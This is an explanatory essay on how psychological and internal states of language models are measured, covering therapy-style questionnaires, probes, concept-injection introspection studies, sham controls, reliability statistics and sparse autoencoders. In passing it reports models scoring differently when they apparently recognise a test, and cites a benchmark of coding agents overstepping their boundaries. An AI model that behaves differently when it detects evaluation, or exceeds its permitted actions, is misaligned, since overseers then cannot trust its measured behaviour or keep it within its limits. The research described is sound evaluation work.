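In *When AI Takes the Couch*, first released in December 2025 and since expanded, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were therapy clients, asked them questions from a therapists' list and then gave them a long series of clinical questionnaires. The models described their early training as a chaotic childhood, later training as punishment and safety testing as betrayal. Claude repeatedly declined the client role.

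The questionnaire scores depended heavily on how the questions were presented and on the therapist's manner. ChatGPT in its extended-thinking mode scored 80 out of 80 on a worry questionnaire when given one item at a time, but 16 when given the whole questionnaire in one message. The researchers attribute such drops to the model recognising the test. On the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety scale, the models' scores reached the human range for moderate or severe anxiety in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and 96% of sessions in the style of cognitive therapy. No session with a neutral therapist, or one who kept firm boundaries, reached that range.

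The models' stories about themselves were more robust than their scores. Across 525 sessions, removing the earlier conversation changed the density of the recurring themes by only 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41). Restricting the models' vocabulary reduced explicit training terms by 93%, but related content remained in paraphrase. Similar themes also appeared in a performance review that involved no therapy. This is good evidence that these models readily produce a particular family of stories about themselves, which matters if vulnerable people are talking to them.

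Khadangi and colleagues call the pattern an "alignment conflict schema" and define it as a way the output is organised, with no claim about suffering or a specific internal representation. Their subtitle, however, says the method reveals "internal conflict" in frontier models. The sessions show that the models write about conflict, but not that two processes compete inside the network. Much of the material could have come from published descriptions of how companies train and test chatbots.

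Other titles claim more than the papers themselves do. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian to 22 models. They use "psychological profile" only as shorthand for patterns in the answers. They also found that the depression and anxiety scales were among the least stable across repeated runs and sampling settings, so the title's diagnosis of depression relies on some of the study's least reliable scores.

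### "Brain rot"

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) has a more colourful label but a stronger experiment. The researchers continued training four language models on posts from the social network X. Some copies received junk, defined either by engagement (short, very popular posts) or by content quality, while others received the same amount of text from contrasting posts. Under the engagement definition, as the share of junk rose from 0% to 100%, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.9 to 57.2, and a score for finding the most common words in a long text fell from 84.4 to 52.3. Further training on better material restored only part of the lost performance.

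The models' abilities changed, and the change persists across conversations because it is stored in their weights. The comparison with similarly trained copies also makes the junk text a plausible cause. "Lasting loss of accuracy after training on junk posts" is therefore a fair description. "Rot" suggests organic decay, and "brain" suggests that the same thing happens to people who scroll through such posts, but an experiment on language models can't establish either. The researchers also reported higher scores for "dark traits" such as psychopathy, a label with the same problem as GPT-4's "anxiety".

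### A standard from animal research

Psychiatrists have long used animals to study human disorders, and have had to decide when a rat's fear or passivity is evidence about a patient. The psychologist Paul Willner proposed three criteria in 1984. An animal model has face validity if the animal's behaviour resembles the disorder, predictive validity if treatments that work in people also work in the animal, and construct validity if the same explanation applies to both.

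Learned helplessness shows why similar behaviour isn't enough to justify a borrowed diagnosis. Dogs that had received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, psychologists believed that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. A rival theory held that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment, so Amat and colleagues tested them by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were successfully ending their shocks. If helplessness has to be learned, these rats should have been fine afterwards, because they had control. Instead, the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control, as the rival theory predicted.

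Schulz and Scheuber adapt this reasoning to machines. Face validity is of little use for a language model, since a model trained on descriptions of anxiety will naturally produce something that resembles it. Treatment response has the same weakness when the treatment is itself a text. They replace Willner's criteria with three demands:

- Cause: the researchers compare the model with an identical copy that didn't go through the experience, and establish what changed and whether it lasts.
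- Alternatives: they rule out other explanations, including continuation of familiar text, a character the model is playing, and a questionnaire that doesn't work on machines.
- Correspondence: the results match one theory of the human process and contradict its rivals.

When a change is stored in a model's weights, evaluators can't forecast its effects from the prompt. Schulz and Scheuber instead propose testing a "told copy", the untrained model with the training material, or a description of it, in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, a description was enough to produce the result.

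Schulz and Scheuber then applied the criteria to 43 published studies. Eleven studies fully met the first criterion and 25 partly met it. None of the studies of models trained on text had tested whether familiar text could explain the result. In 13 studies, the data supported an alternative explanation. Only three studies compared a named psychiatric theory with its rivals, and none of those comparisons was conclusive. Two language models coded the studies and no person checked the coding, though both models assigned the same overall class to 41 of the studies. The criteria are stricter than some research needs. A safety team that wants to know whether a model will behave badly doesn't need to show that it does so for human reasons, and Schulz and Scheuber don't fault such teams for leaving that question open.

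### Metrics kept by habit

Metrics that don't borrow psychiatric terms can also acquire meanings through long use. BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, counts how many short word sequences a generated text shares with a human-written reference. If the reference is "The doctor arrived late", then "The doctor arrived early" shares three of its four words with it, while "The physician was not on time" shares one of its six. A score based on word overlap is therefore higher for the sentence with the opposite meaning. BLEU can still be useful for comparing similar translation systems over many sentences, but it is a poor measure of whether a text is accurate or coherent.

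In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on language generation published between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics. BLEU and ROUGE, a related score for summaries, remained common even for open-ended tasks such as dialogue, where many replies are equally good. In papers on dialogue and summarisation, these general metrics tended to appear alongside the qualities researchers discuss most often, such as fluency, coherence and relevance. Two annotators examined 183 mentions of metrics in 50 papers and found that only 21% to 36% stated which quality the metric was supposed to measure.

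Yang and colleagues call the persistence of the older scores "metric inertia". *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) lists the habitual use of metrics with known weaknesses among 22 recurring concerns in four decades of literature. Researchers have some reason to keep a familiar score, since it lets them compare a new system with old ones, but they can make that comparison without knowing what the score means.

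Newer methods have repeated the pattern. By 2025, 46% of the papers used a language model as a judge, while 43% used human evaluators. Of the 679 papers that used such a judge over the whole period, 254 compared its ratings with people's. In a subset of 70 papers read by hand, the judges' ratings agreed moderately well with human ratings of overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. If the labels used to train a "coherence" probe come from a language model, they may therefore match human judgements of coherence only loosely.

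### When a new name is justified

Researchers still need to invent terms, because networks do things for which no good word exists and a description of the full procedure is too long to repeat in every sentence. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that gravity, motivation and intelligence are also constructs, and that science routinely treats such abstractions as if they were concrete things. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* expects the first constructs for AI to be partial or biased, as early constructs in psychology were, and to improve as researchers study them. Requiring a perfect definition from the start would prevent that improvement.

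A name that hasn't been tested hasn't been shown to be wrong. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading because evidence for their validity is widely lacking. That is a good reason to doubt them, but some may well measure what their names suggest.

A new term should at least have a definition that works without the metaphor, a procedure for measuring it and some possible result that would count against it. Schulz and Scheuber's own term, "machine-native", meets these requirements. It describes a change in a machine that familiar text doesn't explain and that no theory of a human process has yet been shown to match. Forecasts and told copies provide the procedure, and the label no longer applies if the forecasts predict the change. "Alignment conflict schema" also does fairly well. The recurring themes could have disappeared when Khadangi and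 colleagues removed the conversation history or left the therapy setting, but they didn't. The consultant's "coherence index" has no definition that works without the metaphor.

### The replacement test

McDermott's G0034 suggests examining a label by replacing it in the claim with a literal description of what the researchers did and the number they got, then checking which conclusions still follow.

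| With the label | With a literal description |
|---|---|
| Trauma stories more than doubled GPT-4's anxiety | GPT-4's answers to 20 questionnaire items added up to 67.8 instead of 30.8 when a trauma story came before each item |
| Therapy reveals internal conflict in chatbots | Three families of chatbots, addressed as therapy clients, often described their training as punishment |
| Junk posts give language models brain rot | After more training on short, popular posts, a model answered 57.2% of science questions correctly, compared with 74.9% after training on other posts |
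| The assistant has high internal coherence | A chatbot wrote "0.87" |

The third claim becomes less vivid but is still an important finding for anyone choosing training data. Nothing remains of the fourth. The first two become claims about text, and the replacement makes it clear what further evidence they need. For instance, if Ben-Zion and colleagues want to recommend relaxation texts for mental-health chatbots, they could measure whether the chatbots give better advice after such a text, with or without the questionnaire total.

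The test also works on scores that do come from activations. "The model's uncertainty was 0.8" might become "a weighted sum of 4,096 activations at layer 15, fitted to separate right from wrong answers on one benchmark, was 0.8". A reader of the second version is more likely to ask how the sum behaves on other questions.

Evidence can justify a label that means more than the literal description of a measurement, as it did for thermometers. Experiments could justify calling the layer-15 score "uncertainty" if they showed that the score predicts errors on new kinds of question, and that it changes when a question becomes harder but not when it only becomes longer.

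## Numbers that a model gives about itself

Asking a model for a number is much easier than fitting a probe, because anyone can type "How uncertain are you, from 0 to 9?" into a chat window and get an answer. Researchers collect confidence ratings this way, and Anthropic has had its models rate their own sentiment for its welfare assessments. A self-report is only text, but it could indirectly measure a state inside the network, as a patient's rating measures pain, if that state affects the number in the right way.

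### Criteria for a self-report

Like GPT-4's anxious answers, a model's description of its own state may be no more than a likely continuation of the text. To separate such descriptions from introspection, Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes four criteria:

- Accuracy: the report is true of the model's internal state.
- Grounding: the report depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but if it learned the phrase in training, the report isn't grounded.
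- Internality: the state affects the report inside the network and not through the model's own earlier text. A model that has written three gloomy paragraphs and then rates itself as sad may only be drawing on the paragraphs, which anyone could read.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before it reports it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. "I am thinking about love" might be a stock phrase that ends in the stimulated word.

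Lindsey doesn't test the fourth criterion directly. Experiments can test the first three, but someone with only a chat window can't test grounding, because that requires changing the model's internal state while keeping the text the same.

The criteria also don't specify which moment the report is about. An evaluator who asks how a model feels after a long conversation wants to know about the conversation, but the model computes its answer after processing the question.

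### Before and after the question

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared ratings with probe scores at both moments in eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. The topics ranged from sourdough baking to a rejected application, and the researchers wrote 40 of the 100 to bring out a particular state.

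They fitted four probes to each model: wellbeing (sad to happy), interest, focus and impulsivity. To get the wellbeing direction, for example, they had the model answer neutral questions under instructions to be sad or happy, then took the difference between the average activations under the two instructions, adjusted for how much each activation varied.

After each reply, they made a copy of the conversation and added a question to it, such as how happy the model was "right now, from 0 to 9". The question never entered the original conversation, so it couldn't affect later turns. The rating r was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the model's output probabilities:

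r = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9).

If the model gives 5 a probability of 0.75 and 6 a probability of 0.25, the rating is 5.25. This preserves differences that disappear when the model just writes "5". The most probable digit varied little across conversations. Its entropy was 0.53 to 1.06 bits, depending on the state, out of a possible 3.32.

A weak link between ratings and probes could result from faulty probes, so Martorell and Bianchi first checked the probes without using ratings. They steered each model in both directions along each probe and asked another model which of the two replies sounded happier, more interested and so on. It picked the expected reply 63% to 97% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They also told the models to reply in, for example, the happiest or the saddest way possible, then removed the instruction and measured the probe's score on the reply. The scores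 differed in the expected direction for all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was significant for 31.

The ratings were only weakly related to probe scores taken before the question. The link was positive and significant in 13 of the 32 combinations, and in those the probe scores explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the ratings. For scores taken at the start of the answer, the link was positive and significant in 19 combinations, and in those the average was 13.6%. Averaged over all 32 combinations, to avoid counting only the successes, the figures are 1.0% and 8.4%. Over the ten turns, the average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell.

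The difference comes from the question, not from the fact that the earlier reading was averaged over a whole reply while the later one came from a single token. Single-token readings at the start of the previous reply and of the next ordinary reply were also only weakly linked to the ratings. Part of the difference is to be expected, since the model computes the digit from the activations at the token where the later reading was taken, and a probe there may pick up the answer as it forms.

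Asking the model about its feelings also shifted the probe scores. The score at the start of the answer differed from the score at the start of the next ordinary reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the scores just as far and, on average, in the same direction, so mentioning feelings can't be the cause. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking shifts the model's internal state. The probes could also be reacting to the model being about to write a single digit, since the researchers fitted and checked them on ordinary replies, not on one-digit answers.

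Most of the ordering of conversations by score disappeared after the question. The median correlation was 0.50 between scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies, but only 0.12 between scores at the start of the rating and at the start of the next ordinary reply. A constant shift would have done little harm, because it would have preserved the ordering.

However, when the researchers steered a model along the probe direction for a state, the rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. Switching from steering one way to steering the other changed the rating by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. This is evidence against the ratings being stock answers unconnected with these directions. There is weaker evidence that the probe directions affect the ratings more than other directions do. In the two smallest Llama models, the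 researchers also tried 20 random directions of the same size, and the probe direction had a larger effect than all of them in only four of eight cases.

Steering only part of the text showed when steering affects the ratings. In Llama 3B, steering before the question hardly changed three of the four ratings, although it moved the probe score on the last reply by 9 to 16 times its usual spread. It shifted the fourth rating, focus, by 0.81 points, compared with 2.75 points when the whole text was steered. Steering only from the question onwards produced most of the full effect for all four states. By the grounding criterion, most of these ratings depend on activations during the answer, not on the state during the conversation.

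Each rating should also follow its own probe more closely than the others, so a happiness rating should follow the happiness probe most closely. Ratings were most strongly linked to their own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and randomly reassigning the four probes would give 8 on average. In Llama 8B, an increase of one standard deviation in the interest probe's score was associated with an increase of 0.77 standard deviations in the wellbeing rating, compared with 0.10 for the wellbeing probe. The ratings therefore cannot be read as specific measures of the states named in the questions. It is also unclear whether they were about the model, because self-ratings rose and fell with the model's ratings of how the user seemed (associations of 0.27 to 0.38) almost as much as with its ratings of how "the assistant" seemed (0.31 to 0.44).

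Neither the link before the question nor the specificity improved consistently with model size, though commercial models may be much larger than 27 billion parameters. An earlier version of the study reported a much stronger link before the question, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 in Llama 3B over 40 conversations. The later version used more conversations, built its probes differently and adjusted for changes over the ten turns. The link's strength seems to depend heavily on these choices.

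These results may not apply to confidence ratings. Martorell and Bianchi cite Kumaran and colleagues, who found that a model's stated confidence comes from a representation that forms while the model writes its answer and persists until someone asks for the rating. They also cite a study of multiple-choice questions in which asking for confidence barely changed the answer probabilities. An evaluator therefore has more reason to take a confidence rating seriously than a happiness rating, at least as a starting point.

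### Injecting a concept

Nobody knows a model's true state in an ordinary conversation, so researchers have to rely on a probe. Lindsey avoided this problem by putting a known pattern into the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. To make a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this difference to the activations at one layer while the model processed a question. The model was told in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so on half the trials, and was asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

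A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified it correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text rather than from its internal state. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard production models reported an injected thought.

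Lindsey also checked whether injection makes a model more likely to say yes in general. Injecting the same patterns during unrelated questions whose answer was no did not make it say yes more often. Random patterns were much less effective than concept patterns, leading to success in only 9 of 100 trials even at a greater strength.

In a second experiment, the researcher put an unrelated word into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When the researcher injected the pattern for that word into the activations before the forced reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the reply did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible text.

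These results are good evidence of grounding for a few narrow reports, but the ability was unreliable. When the prompt left out the explanation and asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 trials suggested introspective awareness. Lindsey adds that other details in a successful answer may be invented. For example, a model that correctly detects a pattern related to shouting may also describe it as "overly intense", but the experiment gives no reason to believe that description.

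### Detecting that something changed, but not what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two very large open models, using 821 concepts. It varied the layer and strength of the injection and excluded garbled or irrelevant replies.

| Result | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection, lowest to highest layer average | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
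| Named the right concept, lowest to highest layer average | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The identification rates may be too high, because the judge model was told to accept loosely related words. The false-alarm rates of zero are also uncertain. If Qwen's true rate were 10%, 30 trials would still produce no false alarms about 4% of the time.

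Lederman and Mahowald also replicated the check for a general tendency to answer yes, and found little sign of one. They then tried questions closer to the original. In the third-person control, they gave the model a transcript in which a researcher asked another model about injected thoughts, and asked whether that other model had received an injection. The transcript contained no evidence either way. Yet when they injected a concept into the model reading the transcript, at many layers it answered yes about as often as it did when asked about itself. At those layers, a yes answer shows only that injection makes the model more likely to answer yes to this kind of question.

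At some earlier layers, the models answered yes about themselves considerably more often than about the other model, but they also gave false answers to other questions. In one such setting, Qwen agreed in 29% of cases that it could feel its hands and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rate for concepts injected into itself. The difference is modest evidence of introspection, and it supports a claim much better than the raw detection rate does.

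Wrong guesses such as "apple" suggest that the models detect an anomaly without knowing its content. Qwen usually guessed a common, concrete, pleasant noun unrelated to the injected concept, whereas a model with partial access to "hurricane" might be expected to guess "storm" or "wind". When Qwen did name the right concept, it generally did so later in its reply, after continued injection could have pushed its wording towards that concept. If the injection stopped before the reply began, Qwen still reported an injection nearly as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less when the injection was at the middle and later layers.

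In another experiment, the researchers improved identification more than detection by replacing the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept word itself. At layer 35, this raised Qwen's correct identifications from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection comes from an internal signal, while the name the model gives comes from steering and other cues. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a model to rate a particular state, because a rating of "distress" or "uncertainty" depends on identifying the content.

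### Sham interventions

Any claim that a model can detect changes to its activations needs sham runs, in which the researchers ask the same questions but change nothing. Let H be the share of real interventions after which the model answers yes, and F the share of sham runs after which it also answers yes. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC reduces to

AUROC = 0.5 + (H − F)/2.

A model that answers yes on 90% of real runs and 90% of sham runs scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A model that answers yes on 20% of real runs but never on a sham run scores 0.6. Qwen's best layer average was 53.9% with no observed false alarms, which corresponds to a score of about 0.77.

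*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) applied this test to eight open models with 0.5 billion to 15 billion parameters. Each model received an ordinary benchmark question, and on some runs Ferrara altered a part of the residual stream, an attention head (one of the units in a layer's attention part) or an SAE feature. The model then had to state whether its computation had changed. No model could tell real interventions from sham ones. The pooled AUROC over 11,216 pairs of trials was 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing, and a statistical test put any advantage over guessing below 0.0015. This bound is stronger evidence that the models lack the ability than a non-significant difference would be, since that could occur because a study is too small.

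Two further checks make it unlikely that the test was too insensitive. Ferrara trained one model to report this type of intervention, and it correctly classified all 100 real and all 100 sham runs, using directions it hadn't encountered in training. In the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the intervention strength, a linear probe detected the interventions from the activations with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%. The untrained models' answers did not convey this information, but Qwen2.5-7B's confidence conveyed a little of it. The model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was less confident after a real intervention (AUROC 0.647).

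Ferrara planned two more controls: a random change that disrupts the later computation as much as the real one does, and a separate copy of the model that is given only the visible output. Only one model received a fully matched random change. This gap matters much less for a result at chance than it would for a success, which might have come from the model detecting general damage or reading its own odd text.

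The result shows that an evaluator can't assume every language model has this ability. It is consistent with the replication on Qwen and Llama, because those models were many times larger and their prompt explained the injection in detail.

### How a change reaches the answer

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) found that even fairly small models can report some internal changes if the task is easier. The researchers gave models with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters a list of ten labelled words. They injected a concept at one of the ten positions or made no change, and the model had to answer with the position's label or "none". They took the answer from the probabilities for the first output token, so the model could not draw on text it had already written, and no judge model had to interpret a reply.

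The three models named the right position in 44%, 54% and 66% of cases, averaged over six ways of labelling the ten positions, while guessing would give 10%. The conditions were favourable, because Zou and colleagues chose the best layer and strength for each model and kept only the 300 concepts on which it had done best in a separate calibration. The labels also made a large difference. On runs without an injection, Llama 8B correctly answered "none" 70% of the time with the digits in order, but only 13% of the time with the digits shuffled, and reported a non-existent change on the other 87%.

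To find out how the injection affects the answer, Zou and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with their values from another run. They found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that influenced which position it chose. When the two groups' outputs came from runs with injections at different positions, the model usually reported the position from the router heads' run. Restoring the gate heads to their values without an injection suppressed position reports, even when the router heads still carried the location.

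This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's report about itself can satisfy the grounding criterion. The researchers changed the model's internal state, traced part of the route from that state to the answer, and then blocked that route. However, the report was about the location of an artificial pattern, which is very different from a rating of wellbeing.

### What a bare number supports

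The best argument for treating self-reports as a potential measuring instrument is that models can be trained to make them more accurate. Ferrara's trained model shows that a model can learn to report an internal state and that its reports can be checked on new cases. Lindsey describes a related study by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained two OpenAI models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could report the weights without observing their own choices, and further training made their reports more accurate. But in both studies, the researchers knew the right answer because they had created the state themselves. Nobody can supply correct labels for a model's happiness, and training it to give calm, consistent ratings would teach it to give those ratings whether or not it had access to any such state.

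A model's self-rating can still be useful if asking for it changes the model's state. Psychologists use questionnaires even though reporting an emotion can change how people respond to it. But the answer has to preserve information about the state before the question, and in *Don't Ask* it preserved very little. Martorell and Bianchi asked in a copy of the conversation, which keeps the question from affecting the rest of the original conversation but not from affecting the rating.

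Suppose a report on a chatbot states, "Distress: 2 out of 9," a rating the model gave when asked. The number shows how the model answered that question in that conversation. A reader needs other evidence to conclude anything more, including that the model's distress was low when it answered or before anyone asked.

| Further evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Ratings from many very different conversations | Whether the number changes with the conversation or is always about 2 |
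| Ratings of the user's distress and of the model's other states | Whether the rating is specific to the model and to distress |
| Scores from a tested probe, read before the question | How far the rating reflects activations during the conversation |
| Changes to the activations before the question, with sham runs | Whether the rating depends causally on that earlier state |

The first two require only a chat window. If the model answers 2 after a friendly chat about baking, after an hour of abuse, and when asked about a distraught user, an evaluator has good reason to leave the number out of the report.

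## Repeatability, and why a repeatable score can still mislead

A distress rating that is always 2 out of 9 repeats perfectly but is uninformative. A rating that jumped from 2 to 7 when someone reran the same conversation would be no more informative, because a useful score also has to repeat. In standard test theory, a score's correlation with any other measure can't, except by chance, exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If two runs of a score correlate 0.36, its correlation with the model's error rate, for example, should not exceed 0.6.

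### What to repeat

An evaluator should change whatever ought to make no difference and see how much the score moves.

| What changes | What stays the same | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed for sampling answers | Model, questions and wording | Standard error |
| The whole run | The set of models or texts, and the test | Test-retest correlation |
| Prompt wording | The meaning of the question | Correlation between versions |
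| Items | The construct | Cronbach's alpha |
| Order of the answer options | The question and the options | Share of answers that stay the same |
| Judge model | The replies | Cohen's kappa |
| Seed or texts for fitting a probe or SAE | The model under study | Spread across refits |

Repeating a measurement adds no information when nothing in it is random, as when a fixed probe is run on a fixed text. *Projected Distillation* (2026), a paper on a training method for language models, points out that the repeats then have a standard deviation of zero, which is not evidence that the average is precise.

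### Standard error and test-retest correlation

The standard error is the typical distance between an average score and the value that unlimited data would give. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance behind it into two parts: differences between questions (V_q) and differences between sampled answers to the same question (V_s). With N questions and K answers to each,

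standard error = √((V_q + V_s/K)/N).

Suppose a model always gets the same 50 of 100 questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the others. Then V_q, the variance between questions, is 0.0625, and V_s, the average variance between answers to the same question, is 0.125. With one answer per question, the standard error of the model's average score is 0.043. Ten answers per question reduce it to 0.027, but getting it below 0.025 takes more questions, no matter how many answers are sampled for each.

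An error bar covers only what the researchers varied. In *Projected Distillation*, three training runs differing only in random seed produced models that scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on the same mathematics benchmark. Sampling many answers from the first model would give a small standard error, but would not reveal that a second training run might score less than half as much. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice the usual sampling error for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Probes and SAEs are also trained, so researchers should refit them several times and report the spread.

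An evaluator needs scores for several models or texts to calculate a test-retest correlation. Adding the same amount to every score in one run doesn't change the correlation. If three models score 1, 2 and 3 on the first run and 3, 4 and 5 on the second, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every score rose by 2.

Rerunning a model is an easier test than retesting a person, whose mood and circumstances may have changed. For this reason, *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), which uses language models to simulate survey respondents, reports "generative stability" instead of "test-retest reliability". Its average correlations of 0.63 to 0.69 are close to the 0.65 to 0.85 typical of short personality questionnaires in people, but only random sampling differs between the model's runs.

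### Cronbach's alpha

Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency across a group of respondents. For k items with an average correlation of r between pairs, the standardised version is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 3/3.7 = 0.81. Thirty items with the same average correlation give 9/9.7 = 0.93. A long questionnaire can therefore have a high alpha even if its items are only loosely related.

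Before calculating alpha, researchers have to score all the items in the same direction. On a 1–5 anxiety scale, for example, they replace each answer to "I feel calm" with 6 minus the answer, so that a higher number always means more anxiety.

### Cohen's kappa

When two judges sort replies into categories, they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

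where Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each category. Suppose two judge models each label 5 of 100 replies as deceptive, but only 2 of these are the same replies. They agree on 94 replies in total, which sounds impressive. Chance alone would give 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is only 0.37.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared the verdicts of 21 judge models with the labels in MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot replies. The judge with the highest kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, matched 84.9% of the labels, but its kappa was 0.511. Averaged over the judges, raw agreement was 38.6 percentage points higher than kappa.

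Kappa can also understate agreement when one category is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, reports a judge whose kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for violations that involve reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare types of violation. A few disagreements on rare cases can bring kappa close to zero even when the raters agree on hundreds of ordinary ones, so the full counts are more informative than kappa alone. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) adds that kappa assumes the same two raters for every item, whereas many evaluations rotate their judges. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, allows for changing raters.

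### Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds

Scores based on a model's internals can fail a repeatability test too. An SAE starts training from random values, and different starting values may produce a different dictionary of features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, a small and much-studied language model, changing only the random starting values. Each SAE had 16,384 features. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7.

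About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they matched a feature in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. Much longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. An older SAE design had under 1% unstable features, but it reproduced the original activations less accurately.

The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. They were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. But they weren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that although the unstable features of one SAE rarely recurred individually in another, together they covered much the same region of activation space as the other SAE's unstable features. In the same way, two people can cover the same map with different axes, one using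 north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

Someone who reports that "the deception feature" was active should therefore check whether SAEs trained from other seeds contain a matching feature. Accurate reconstruction can't replace this check. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes cases with limited training in which reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving, but the directions from different seeds were hardly more alike than those in random dictionaries. Even a match across seeds doesn't confirm the label, because a feature that responds to the word "lie" might recur in all 96 SAEs without detecting deception.

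### Response bias and reverse-keyed items

Questionnaires are the clearest example of how a score can be consistent for the wrong reason. A respondent may tend towards one end of the scale whatever the question asks, which psychologists call a response bias. Personality tests guard against this by mixing two kinds of item. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things", indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", indicates less. The GAD-7 anxiety scale from the therapy-client study has only forward-keyed items, so a habit of choosing high answers would by itself produce a high anxiety score.

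Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this design to study why models score differently. They gave 56 models a 300-item personality test and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. The test covers the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They also used 24 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires and choice tasks, for a total of 29 instruments.

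Their analysis starts from an equation for a single answer x:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the response bias and ε is noise. The sign k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, which leaves a forward mean F and a reverse mean R:

F = θ + b
R = 2m − θ + b.

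The bias raises both means, while the trait raises one and lowers the other. Half the difference between the means therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

θ = m + (F − R)/2
b = (F + R)/2 − m.

Suppose a model answers a neuroticism test on a 1–5 scale, with a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.8. The midpoint is 3, so the trait estimate is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 and the bias is 4.0 − 3 = 1.0. A test with only forward items could give 4.2 on every run, which looks highly neurotic, while a test with only reverse items could give 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 on every run, which looks rather calm.

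The same equations show what drives the differences between respondents. If they differ only in the trait, someone with a higher F has a lower R, and the correlation between the two means is −1. If they differ only in bias, F and R rise together and the correlation is +1. When both vary independently,

Cov(F, R) = Var(b) − Var(θ).

F and R each have a variance of Var(θ) + Var(b), ignoring noise. Dividing the covariance by this gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives bias's share of the variation between respondents:

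Var(b) / (Var(θ) + Var(b)) = (1 + ρ)/2.

Meyer and colleagues found opposite signs in people and models for all five traits.

| Trait | Forward–reverse correlation, people | Forward–reverse correlation, models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
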